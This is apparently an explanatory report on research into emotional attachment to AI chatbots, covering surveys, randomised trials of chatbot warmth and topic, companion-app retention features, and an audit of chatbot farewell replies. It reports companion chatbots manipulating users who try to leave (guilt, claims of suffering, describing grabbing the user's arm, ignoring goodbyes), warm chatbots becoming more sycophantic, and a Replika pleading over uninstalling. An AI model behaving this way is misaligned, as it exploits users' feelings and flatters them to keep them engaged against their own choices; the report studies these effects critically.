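Even if every participant had responded, the study would not have shown what share of all users stop, because it included no new users. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, and half had used it for over a year. Most people who give up on an app probably do so in the first few days, so more than a quarter of the people who try Character.AI almost certainly stop within a year.

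People can also become less attached to a chatbot without leaving it. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available" fell from 4.97 in the first survey to 4.46 in the second. Agreement with feeling out of touch after time away fell further, from 3.54 to 2.72. The loss of intensive users between surveys could account for much of these declines, so they are only weak evidence that attachment fades. Still, the averages suggest that the typical user of a companion site is mildly fond of the chatbots and does not feel lost without them.

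### Do practical motives lead to problematic use?

General-purpose assistants have far more users than Character.AI, and most people start using them for practical reasons. If even a small share later lost control of their use, many people would be affected. Two linked studies looked for this loss of control in the same people.

In the summer of 2024, Mohit Chandra and colleagues ran a five-week experiment with 149 American adults. They asked 89 participants to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about social and emotional matters, for example to manage stress or talk through a personal struggle. The other 60 carried on as normal. The first group grew more attached to the AI and found it more empathetic, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence.

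Because the researchers told people what to do, this is better evidence than a survey of people who choose to confide in a chatbot. It suggests that a few weeks of emotional conversation can create some attachment without making the average person dependent. But it is very weak evidence about rare cases. If 2% of people would become dependent under these conditions, a group of 89 would contain one or two of them, too few to noticeably change the average.

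A year later, Jina Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the same people for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. They found no reliable difference in problematic use between those who had spent five weeks confiding in an AI and those who hadn't. The motivations people had reported in 2024 mattered more. Those who had been keener to use AI for company, escape from their problems, entertainment or practical purposes, such as learning or finding information, reported more problematic use in 2025. The correlation was weakest for practical purposes (0.31, compared with 0.51 for company).

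Wanting practical help from AI may have predicted trouble only because the same people also wanted entertainment or company. People who are enthusiastic about AI for one reason tend to be enthusiastic for others. When the researchers entered all four motives into one analysis, none stood out, and the coefficient for practical motives fell to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

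Suh and colleagues propose that practical motives lead to problematic use when people begin to use AI for emotional purposes. To test this, they added emotional purposes to the analysis, and the link between practical motives and problematic use fell from about 0.30 to 0.02. How often people used AI accounted for much less of the link.

This fits the story of Ana, who opened ChatGPT for an email and later came back for comfort. But it doesn't show that anyone in the study changed in this way, because the researchers asked about emotional purposes only in 2025, in the same survey as problematic use. Some participants may have used AI to manage their feelings all along, and others may have lost control of their use before they found emotional reasons for it. The researchers say they would need repeated measurements to see whether people's purposes had shifted.

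The wording of the questions probably also exaggerates the result. Only two statements measured emotional purposes. One was that the person used AI "to overcome certain difficulties", which a programmer with a stubborn bug could agree with. The other was "to manage my feelings", which is very close to turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. The questionnaire on problematic use covers that too, so the result partly reflects people agreeing with two similar statements.

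Only seven of the 114 people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale, and nobody averaged as high as "somewhat agree". Nearly a quarter disagreed with every statement. The motives therefore mostly predicted how strongly people disagreed that they had a problem.

With seven cases, the true share among people like these could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%. The midpoint is not a clinical threshold, so this is not a rate of addiction. The share may be too low for the original group, because the 35 people who didn't return were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental-health condition. It also can't be applied to the general public, because the researchers deliberately recruited many people with such conditions for the original experiment.

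The motives were fairly stable. People who ranked high on them in the summer of 2024 mostly still ranked high a year later (the correlation was 0.75). The correlation could be this high even if everyone had shifted in the same direction, or if a few people had changed a great deal. But if many practical users had become emotional ones while the rest stayed the same, the ranking should have changed more.

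## Does a chatbot's behaviour cause attachment?

A chatbot's behaviour does cause attachment to some extent. In a randomised trial with about 2,000 people, those who talked to a warm chatbot for a month were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when their chats ended than those who talked to a cold one. A trial half that size, which varied ChatGPT's voice and the topic of conversation, found no clear effect on emotional dependence.

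It is hard to tell from surveys whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment, because people choose their own chatbots. Someone who wants affection will probably pick an affectionate chatbot, and might have grown attached to a less affectionate one too. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the chatbots at random. The groups start out alike on average, including in how lonely they are, so if they differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the chatbots caused the difference.

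### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks), ran their trial in the spring of 2025. All participants talked to the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers varied how relationship-seeking its behaviour was.

The team did this with a *steering vector* rather than written instructions such as "be warm and friendly", because users can easily undo instructions. When the team simulated users who demanded a different style halfway through a chat, models that had only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while models with a steering vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

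A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to work on. A steering vector for warmth is another list of numbers, which the software adds to the activations at a single layer. If *a* stands for the activations and *v* for the vector, the model continues with *a* + λ*v* instead of *a*. Increasing the multiplier λ (lambda) makes warm replies more likely, and a negative value makes cold, formal ones more likely.

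To find the vector, the team used about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold reply to the same message. The warm replies had features such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. The team then trained the vector so that adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely.

The trial used five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving Llama unchanged. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the text seemed steadily warmer at higher settings and still made sense. The team estimates that the median model released in 2025 would score about 0.28 on this scale.

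Turning up the dial made the model much more *sycophantic* (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) as well as warmer. In the team's tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to agreement rather than friendliness. A company that wanted to make its chatbot less habit-forming would need to know which mattered more, but this trial can't separate them.

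The researchers also randomised the conversation topics and the chatbot's memory. Half the participants talked about their emotional and personal lives, choosing from 25 topics about health, career and relationships. The other half debated British policy with the chatbot, which argued in favour of each proposal. Separately, half the participants had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the other half had one that started afresh each day.

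Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. They chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a companion study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons within them.

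### Liking the chatbot and wanting it

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure people get from something, from *wanting*, the urge to have it again. They usually occur together, but one can be strong while the other is weak. For example, a smoker may stand in the rain for a cigarette he barely enjoys.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every chat by asking participants how likeable and engaging they had found the chatbot. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed each Friday by asking participants how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

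In the first chat, people found the warm versions (settings 0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth chat, the gap was only 4 points. Nearly all of this change came from ratings of the warm versions falling by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rising by 0.19. So people got used to the warmth, but they also came to find the cold versions more engaging. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

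A company that tested its chatbot on first impressions alone would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm one a month later.

Wanting followed a different pattern. Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions. People also felt 10 points more understood by them, relied on them slightly more (2.7 points) and were slightly more comfortable telling them personal things (2.5 points). Average scores for distress, reliance and feeling understood were all between 42 and 50 out of 100. The typical participant was therefore close to neutral about whether separation would make them sad, and the warm versions raised scores a little.

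Separation distress also rose by about 2 points a week with every version, and slightly faster with the warm ones. But most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" in the question meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant for good. People may have become more attached over the month, or they may have had much the same bond from early on and felt it only when the end was near. The 6-point difference between warm and cold versions holds either way, because everyone answered the same question at the same time, but this uncertainty at least partly weakens the claim that wanting grows with exposure.

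People felt less understood as the weeks went by, and the decline was steeper with the warm versions. Novelty also wears off in a healthy friendship, but the friends usually come to know each other better. Kirk and colleagues find it concerning that people felt sadder at parting while also feeling less understood.

### Did people act as though they were attached?

Questionnaire answers can reflect what people think they ought to feel, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave immediately. The pay was the same either way, so anyone who said goodbye did so on their own time.

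Of the participants, 44% said goodbye. They had reported far more separation distress than those who left without saying goodbye (66 against 36), which is a good sign that the questionnaire measured real distress.

However, many people also said goodbye after a single session. The odds were about half those after a month, which works out at roughly 28% of people. Most of them can hardly have been attached after half an hour, so manners or curiosity must explain many of the goodbyes in the longer study too. The warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Those who did seem to have regretted it more often, as 16% felt more negative afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

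Over 20 conversations, the warm versions also made people about 6 points more likely to say that they would seek companionship from AI in future. In the single-session study, the chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to this a month later, so one friendly conversation apparently doesn't change what people want from AI.

People also saw a warm chatbot as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14 points, although the average participant still leaned towards "tool". This shift was already present after a week. After a month, using a warm chatbot also made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious.

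### Why moderate warmth worked best

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting, 0.5, and fell at the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. People may enjoy talking to a chatbot that says it is pleased to hear from them but may be put off by one that reminisces about its childhood.

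The median model of 2025, at 0.28, was already slightly closer to the setting with the strongest effects than to unmodified Llama. This should worry anyone who hopes that people will reject chatbots that try too hard.

The peak may come at a different level of warmth for other people, though. The trial's participants had agreed to talk to an unfamiliar AI for a few minutes a day. A man who has set up his Replika as his wife would presumably find the moderate setting rather cool, and the trial can't show how much warmth would be too much for him.

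### The topic mattered more than the warmth for reliance

The chatbot's warmth and the topic of conversation had different effects. The table gives the average differences, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Outcome | Warm instead of cold chatbot | Emotional instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
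| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with self-disclosure | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Talking about personal matters raised reliance about three times as much as a warm manner did. The gap between emotional and political topics widened from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, even though people found the emotional chats less helpful.

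But some of this gap may come from the team's broad measure of reliance, which counts following the AI's advice as well as wanting to talk to it. A woman who spends a month discussing her marriage with a chatbot will have far more problems to bring back and advice to act on than if she had spent it debating rail fares, however fond she is of the chatbot.

People can act on a chatbot's advice without forming a bond with it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave people one session with GPT-4o to discuss either a personal problem or their hobbies. People readily followed its personal advice, but their wellbeing didn't improve.

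The result for future companionship is harder to explain away, because someone who had debated rail fares could still have said that they wanted an AI companion. For emotional topics, Kirk and colleagues describe increases in attachment as measured by reliance, self-disclosure and feeling understood, but they don't describe an increase in separation distress. The topic clearly affected whether people would bring their problems to a chatbot, but it is less clear that it affected whether they would miss it.

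The chatbot's ability to remember earlier conversations had no detectable effect on most measures, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious. Participants did notice the difference. They scored the chatbot 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember when it could, and 33 when it couldn't.

One reason may be that people mistake a warm manner for memory. Among people whose chatbot remembered nothing, the warm versions still seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. Another reason may be that 20 short chats don't give a chatbot much to remember. Forgetting the name of a user's sister, a small lapse after three weeks, could be painful after three years.

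### What the "dependency" profile means

The averages could hide people who reacted quite differently, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking and separation distress had changed over the month. They sorted participants into four groups by whether each measure had risen or fallen.

| | Separation distress rose | Separation distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
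| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The team describes the 23% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency formation. But many people would fit that description even if the two trends were unrelated. Wanting, measured by distress, rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both by chance. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together, as they normally do.

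The warm chatbot seems to have put extra people into that group. The researchers report a *number needed to harm* of 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones. This measure, taken from epidemiology, is the number of people who have to be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected. It equals 1 divided by the difference in risk, so the difference here is 1/23, or 4.3 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25% of people with a warm chatbot had the profile, compared with about 21% of those with a cold one.

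Emotional topics had as large an effect as warmth when compared with political topics, again one extra case per 23 people. Roughly 27% of people who had both a warm chatbot and emotional topics had the profile, compared with 18% of those who had a cold chatbot and political topics. That is a difference of 9.1 percentage points, or one extra case per 11 people. The two separate effects, of about 4.3 points each, would add up to 8.7, so there is little sign that warmth and emotional topics amplified each other.

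The evidence for warmth alone is also fairly weak. The team used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase, and got a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05, the usual cutoff for significance. The combined result is much stronger (p = 0.002).

The dependency profile is not a diagnosis, because it is based only on the direction of each trend. Someone whose sadness rose from 5 to 8 out of 100 while their liking fell from 90 to 88 could be placed in the dependency group. A person who dreaded losing the chatbot but liked it more each week would be left out, because their liking rose along with their sadness. Fitting the profile also doesn't mean that a person couldn't cope without the chatbot, tried and failed to cut down, or neglected anything for it. Rising distress was the normal pattern, since sadness jumped in the last week.

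The 18% figure supports the same point. The participants had spent a month debating government policy with a deliberately unfriendly chatbot, and hardly anyone would say that nearly a fifth of them were becoming dependent on it.

### Little benefit to wellbeing

A chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and contact with other people), so there was no clear improvement in either that might justify some extra attachment. The margins of error were narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot, by 2.5 points more than after a cold one, but this boost shrank over the month.

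People who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations, too small to notice in an individual. The emotional chats may not have done any harm. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse a month later, while the political group was better. Perhaps discussing policy every day is mildly good for people. However, the comparison with the one-session group wasn't randomised, so the two studies may have attracted slightly different people.

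### The ChatGPT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the main results of the 28-day ChatGPT trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They assigned each of 981 people to one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). At the end they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

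Neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on any of these outcomes at the end of the month, even though the transcripts show that both ChatGPT and its users behaved differently from one condition to another.

Heavier users did worse in every condition, but they had chosen how much to talk. People who trusted ChatGPT more or found it more socially attractive also had higher dependence and problematic use. The researchers hadn't assigned those feelings either, so these links, like correlations in a survey, don't establish cause.

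Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can show whether one way of using it is worse than another, but not whether a month of using it makes people lonelier or more dependent than a month without it.

An engaging voice may have made no difference here, when a warm manner did in the British trial, because a livelier voice is a milder change than a chatbot that claims to have feelings and shows investment in the user. Kirk and colleagues also compared their warm versions with deliberately cold ones, so part of their 6-point difference may come from the cold versions putting people off.

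### Whom people would rather confide in

Shi and colleagues, whose team includes two of the original researchers, later reported a shift in whom people in this same trial preferred to confide in. After a month of personal conversations, the preference for humans had fallen by 10.3% and the preference for AI had risen by 11.6%. They use this shift as evidence of path dependence.

The size of this change is hard to judge because Shi and colleagues don't say whether they mean relative percentages or percentage points. Suppose that 70% of people preferred to confide in a human at the start and 20% preferred an AI (invented numbers). If the figures are percentage points, 59.7% would prefer a human and 31.6% an AI after a month, which would be a striking change. If they are relative percentages, the results would be 62.8% and 22.3%, which would be mostly a drift away from humans with little movement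 towards AI. The figures could mean something else if people answered on a rating scale.

Another reason for caution is that preference wasn't one of the four outcomes in the main report, none of which showed a significant effect. Researchers who measure many things and later pick out one that changed can easily end up with a fluke. In the result's favour, the shift was largest where people had to talk about themselves, smaller where they could choose to, and almost absent where they weren't supposed to. That is the order one would expect if confiding in ChatGPT makes people readier to do it again, though chance could also produce it.

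Nobody told the open-ended group to confide, so its members are probably the trial's closest match to ordinary users. Their preference for AI still rose by 9.5%.

### Do the two trials disagree about personal topics?

Personal topics raised reliance by 8.6 points in the British trial, but topic had no significant effect on emotional dependence in the ChatGPT trial. Both results can be true because a person can rely on a chatbot for advice about their marriage without being emotionally dependent on it. The British trial's closest measure to emotional dependence was separation distress, and emotional topics are not reported to have increased it.

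The comparison groups also differed. One debated policy with a chatbot that always argued one side, which is very different from talking about one's feelings. In the ChatGPT trial, one comparison group had open-ended conversations instead of personal ones, but people could still bring up their feelings.

The ChatGPT trial was also more likely than the British trial to miss a small effect, because it had only about 330 people for each kind of topic, compared with about 1,000. With 330 in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation but could easily miss a difference half that size, so finding no significant effect doesn't rule out a modest one.

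The trials found similar effects on people's intentions. Emotional conversations made people in Britain more likely to say they would seek AI companionship, and personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in an AI. This is reasonable evidence that talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes people want to do it again. There is much less evidence that a few weeks of these conversations makes people unable to do without the chatbot. Consistent with this, 89 people who confided in an AI in the smaller five-week experiment grew more attached but not measurably more dependent.

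### Companion chatbots compared with word games and strangers

Both large trials used general-purpose models, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to chat with it or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Unlike the ChatGPT trial, this one can show whether having a companion makes a difference, because the comparison group didn't use a chatbot.

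On average, three weeks of using Replika made no significant difference to people's loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, only a fairly large effect would have shown up reliably. The result is some evidence against the idea that using Replika for that long either greatly reduces loneliness or cuts people off from their friends. It doesn't show whether people became attached to Replika, since attachment wasn't one of the main outcomes.

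Participants who had a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to were more likely to see Replika as humanlike, and those who saw it as humanlike reported that it had more impact on their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, and that this perception increases the chatbot's effect on their relationships with other people.

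The idea is plausible, but randomisation doesn't support this part of the study, because the researchers randomised who used Replika, not who wanted company or saw it as human. Their measure of impact also ignored whether the effect was good or bad. They asked people to rate how harmful or helpful the chats had been on a seven-point scale, then counted how far each answer was from the middle. Someone who thought Replika had done their friendships a lot of good would get the same score as someone who thought it had done a lot of damage. People who took the study more seriously might also have given stronger answers to every question.

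In another trial, reported in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot?*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-term university students to spend two weeks interacting with a chatbot, interacting with another student or writing short journal entries. Students felt less negative after chatting with the bot than after writing, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely at the end, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

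The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Yet when the study ended, the students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot and then the journal writers, so warm replies were probably not the only reason people came back. The students were also more likely to return a person's care than the chatbot's. UBC News suggests that feeling less lonely may depend partly on being able to care for someone else, which is difficult with a chatbot that has no needs.

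### How far the trials apply to ordinary users

Researchers paid people to take part in these trials. In the British one, participants earned £12 an hour, plus a bonus for each week they completed. The money kept people talking who would otherwise have deleted the app on the second day. Most ordinary users have no such incentive, so the average participant may look more involved than the average person who tries a chatbot.

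Trials that assign people a chatbot probably underestimate, perhaps greatly, how attached the people most at risk become when they want to. A lonely person who looks for a companion late at night chooses the character, the moment and the subject. Trial participants got a chatbot that someone else had set up, and they used it on a schedule, mostly to discuss a prescribed topic. Any attachment they formed is more impressive because they had so little part in shaping the conversations.

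The sessions were also short. In the trial with twenty chats of up to ten minutes each, participants chatted for three hours and 20 minutes at most. The ChatGPT trial required a minimum of about two hours and 20 minutes, and the Replika trial three and a half hours. The heavy Replika users who ranked "friend" as their chatbot's most important role had all been using it for more than three hours a week, so an entire trial would be about a week's use for them.

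Kirk and colleagues varied how warm a chatbot was, but not in a companion app, and Guingrich and Graziano studied Replika without varying its behaviour. A company that runs a companion app could vary warmth in the app itself by randomly giving some new users a slightly less warm version, then comparing how many people in each group were still talking to it every night six months later.

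## Which product features bring users back?

Companion apps offer many reasons to return, from replies in the middle of the night to points for finishing a daily mission, but researchers have tested very few of these features in experiments. The most thorough experiments tested what a chatbot writes when its user says goodbye. They show that some replies keep people chatting for another minute or so, but not that these replies bring anyone back the next day. For most other features, the evidence comes from users' own explanations or from the apps' makers.

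### Instant replies at any hour

A person who can't sleep can open Replika at 3 a.m. and get an answer within seconds. Habits form when the same situation repeatedly leads to the same action and the action is quickly rewarded. If chatting makes a few bad nights more bearable, lying awake may become a cue to open the app. A friend's reply at breakfast might be more comforting, but it comes too late to reinforce a habit of messaging the friend.

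Some early Replika users described this kind of help. In *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents*, Ma, Mei and Su (2023) analysed 120 randomly chosen posts and 2,917 comments from the app's Reddit forum. One user was glad of Replika's company at 3 or 4 in the morning, because their best friend lived an hour away. Another worked nights and had little social life.

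Ma and colleagues count this on-demand support as a benefit, but they also list over-dependence among the app's five main problems. They found that users occasionally became attached, and warned that these users might avoid professional help, which would make the attachment harder to undo. Constant availability could plausibly explain both the benefit and the problem. Replika ran on GPT-3 at the time of the study, and the sample came entirely from a user forum.

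People rarely mention speed when they explain why they can't stop using a chatbot. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, the full paper behind the UBC announcement, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) coded 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own addictive use. The team linked instant answers to only two of them, both about compulsively looking things up. People may take speed for granted, since every chatbot has it. An experiment could test whether speed matters by delaying replies for some users, but none of the trials described so far did so.

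### Agreement and validation

Training on people's ratings makes chatbots more likely to agree with users. When a woman blames her sister for a quarrel, a chatbot will often tell her that her anger makes sense. This validation feels good and is easy to get again, whereas a friend might take the sister's side.

Shen and colleagues linked agreeableness to 13 of the posts and comments, all from people attached to a chatbot as a companion. One of these people had low self-esteem and got hooked on the endless compliments. The best experimental evidence is indirect, because the warm chatbots in the British trial increased attachment but were also far more sycophantic. A better test would compare two equally warm chatbots, one of which disagreed with users more often.

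Validation can also make people less dependent on the app. One user in Ma and colleagues' sample worried that "dating" such an accommodating Replika would create unrealistic expectations of human partners. Instead, the user gained self-esteem and enough confidence to try dating people.

### A character made to order

Replika users choose their companion's name, pronouns and appearance, and can buy it clothes and accessories. According to Ma and colleagues, these purchases don't affect what the language model writes. Replika nevertheless promotes customisation in its App Store listing as a way to make the companion "feel like who they're supposed to be".

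Someone who has spent many evenings designing a character has more to lose by leaving, as the investment model of commitment would predict. A few minutes of design may not be enough to bring a user back. *I downloaded an infamously creepy A.I. bot app* (Taylor, 2022), an article in *Fortune*, describes creating a Replika called Louey, down to his shaggy hair and brown eyes. Louey claimed that other users had verbally abused him, and gave an emotional reply when Taylor mentioned possibly uninstalling the app. Taylor was entertained but didn't expect to use the app regularly.

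Control over a character's personality and the plot probably matters more than control over its clothes. In accounts of compulsive roleplay, Shen and colleagues found 22 mentions of customisation, more than of any other design feature. Another six mentions concerned keeping several chats going at once, often with different versions of the same character. A user who finishes one story can immediately begin another version of it.

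### Relationship labels, some of them paid

In 2023, Replika's paid plan let users choose their relationship with the chatbot, such as mentor, sibling or romantic partner, and this choice could change how it replied. The label could also encourage a routine, such as users saying goodnight to the chatbot as they would to a partner.

About half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier De Freitas study cited in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). People who pay for a virtual girlfriend presumably wanted one already, so this figure doesn't show that the app's romantic setting creates the romance. Paying may also give people a reason to keep using the app, or those who pay may be the ones who would have stayed anyway. The company could test whether the setting itself brings users back by offering it free to a random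 group of new users and checking whether they return more often than the rest.

### Memory of past conversations

Replika stored summaries of earlier chats in a "memory bank", and the companion could store more about its user as it gained levels. But Replika often failed to use what it had stored. People in Ma and colleagues' sample had to remind their Replika of their hobbies, and sometimes even of their names. Since memory made little difference to most outcomes in the month-long British trial, memory is probably not a major reason new users return.

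Memory may do more to stop long-standing users from leaving, because they can't easily take a shared history to another app. Character.AI's account-deletion screen warned people that they would lose their chats and memories, along with "the love that we shared". One user quoted by Shen and colleagues found this manipulative and thought that upset children would change their minds at the last moment. Somebody at the company must have written or approved this fixed warning, whereas a language model may produce a clingy reply that nobody planned.

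### Unprompted messages and notifications

A notification can bring someone back on a day when they had not planned to chat. If a man gets a message saying his companion is thinking of him, and he enjoys replying, he may start to open the app whenever his phone buzzes.

A companion chatbot can also appeal to the wish to look after something. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares these chatbots to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Many owners cared for the creature even though they knew it wasn't alive.

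The evidence on notifications is very thin. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of chatbot interfaces that identified notifications as a possible contributor to addictive use, but don't include them among the main features behind any type of addiction in their own data. Notifications may not matter much, or people may not notice how often one prompts a visit. A company could find out within weeks by switching notifications off for a random half of its new users.

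### Points, levels and Replika's redesign

Replika users earned experience points by chatting. With enough points, the companion reached a new level, which could unlock personality traits, conversation topics and a journal about its time with the user. Paying subscribers earned points faster. Points and levels give users a goal to work toward in an open-ended chat, and a daily mission gives them a reason to open the app that day.

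Replika added these features after many early users stopped using the app, according to *Finding Its Voice*, an entry on the public timeline website Time.Graphics. The entry cites a case study by Game Thinking, a product-design firm, so this is largely a second-hand version of the designers' own account. Seven months after launch, the app had millions of downloads but struggled to keep its users. The team had been adding features without checking whether people needed them.

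The team then began working in six-week rounds, showing people simple storyboards of an idea before building it. Its most promising audience was lonely young adults who wanted a companion at any hour. With their help, the designers created a 30-day "emotional journey" with points and daily missions, which reportedly improved retention.

This account gives no retention figures, and the designers had an interest in describing the redesign as a success. Even if retention did improve, the points may not be the reason, because the team changed several things at once. Its choice of audience may have mattered more. If designers consult lonely people and keep whatever those people like, lonely people will probably return to the app, with or without points.

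In the same period, the company noticed that some users were falling in love with their companions. It responded that "Replika is not a dating app" and urged people to find a human date. It later sold the romantic setting as part of its paid plan.

More recent figures come from the maker of Bside, a game in which players create and raise an AI companion. Deconstructor of Fun's *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed* reports a seven-day return rate 5.4 percentage points higher for days when players went on an adventure than for days when they chatted. The difference appeared in all 24 daily groups old enough to measure. The article notes that this is only a correlation, since adventures attract the keenest players. Keen players probably choose adventures every day, so the consistency across groups doesn't rule out that explanation.

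For *Gamifying intimacy*, Ge and Hu spent nine months using XingYe, a Chinese companion app with role-playing game features, and studied their own experience. They argue that the app's design turns emotional attention into something to sell. Such a study can show how the features work together, but not how much each one affects a typical user.

### What chatbots write when people say goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

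The team then tested six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers sorted the replies by hand and found manipulation in 59% of those from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

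The average was 37.4%, excluding Flourish. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Replies also implied that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned (21%), pressed the user to answer questions (20%), or hinted that the user would miss something (16%). In 13%, the chatbot acted as though the user couldn't leave without its permission, for example by describing itself grabbing their arm. Another 3% ignored the goodbye. These shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

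The 37.4% includes some fairly mild replies, such as "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might also say. Replies that claimed the chatbot would suffer or tried to restrain the user made up at most 13% of all replies from the five apps. But every chatbot was replying to a new user after only four exchanges, so the audit can't show what these apps write to someone who has talked to them every night for two years.

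De Freitas and colleagues don't know why the chatbots do this. Developers may have intended it, or it may be a side effect of training. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so some replies may have come from characters whose creators wanted them to be possessive. That explanation fits Replika less well, because it is presented as a single caring companion.

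### Do these replies work?

The team tested the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table gives the averages from both experiments.

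| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative lines kept people chatting longer. The most effective one added about 80 seconds and three or four messages. The paper reports up to 14 times as many messages as after a neutral farewell, but that multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after the neutral one.

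Some people probably kept talking out of politeness, since the neutral reply closed the conversation while most of the others invited a response. A harmless question such as "Any plans for tonight?" might also have kept people for a while, but the researchers didn't test one. In the 250 continued conversations that they read, 43% of people replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

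About a third of the people who wrote back after Jessie "grabbed" their arm reacted negatively, with replies such as "weirdo...". One person who read that Jessie existed only for them answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every manipulative line, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people sent a quick retort and left.

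Curiosity explained much of the response to "one more thing", but neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. However, people rated these feelings only after chatting, so some of their anger could have resulted from an argument with Jessie rather than led to it.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the curiosity line. It worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't require much of a bond. It made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than those who got a neutral farewell.

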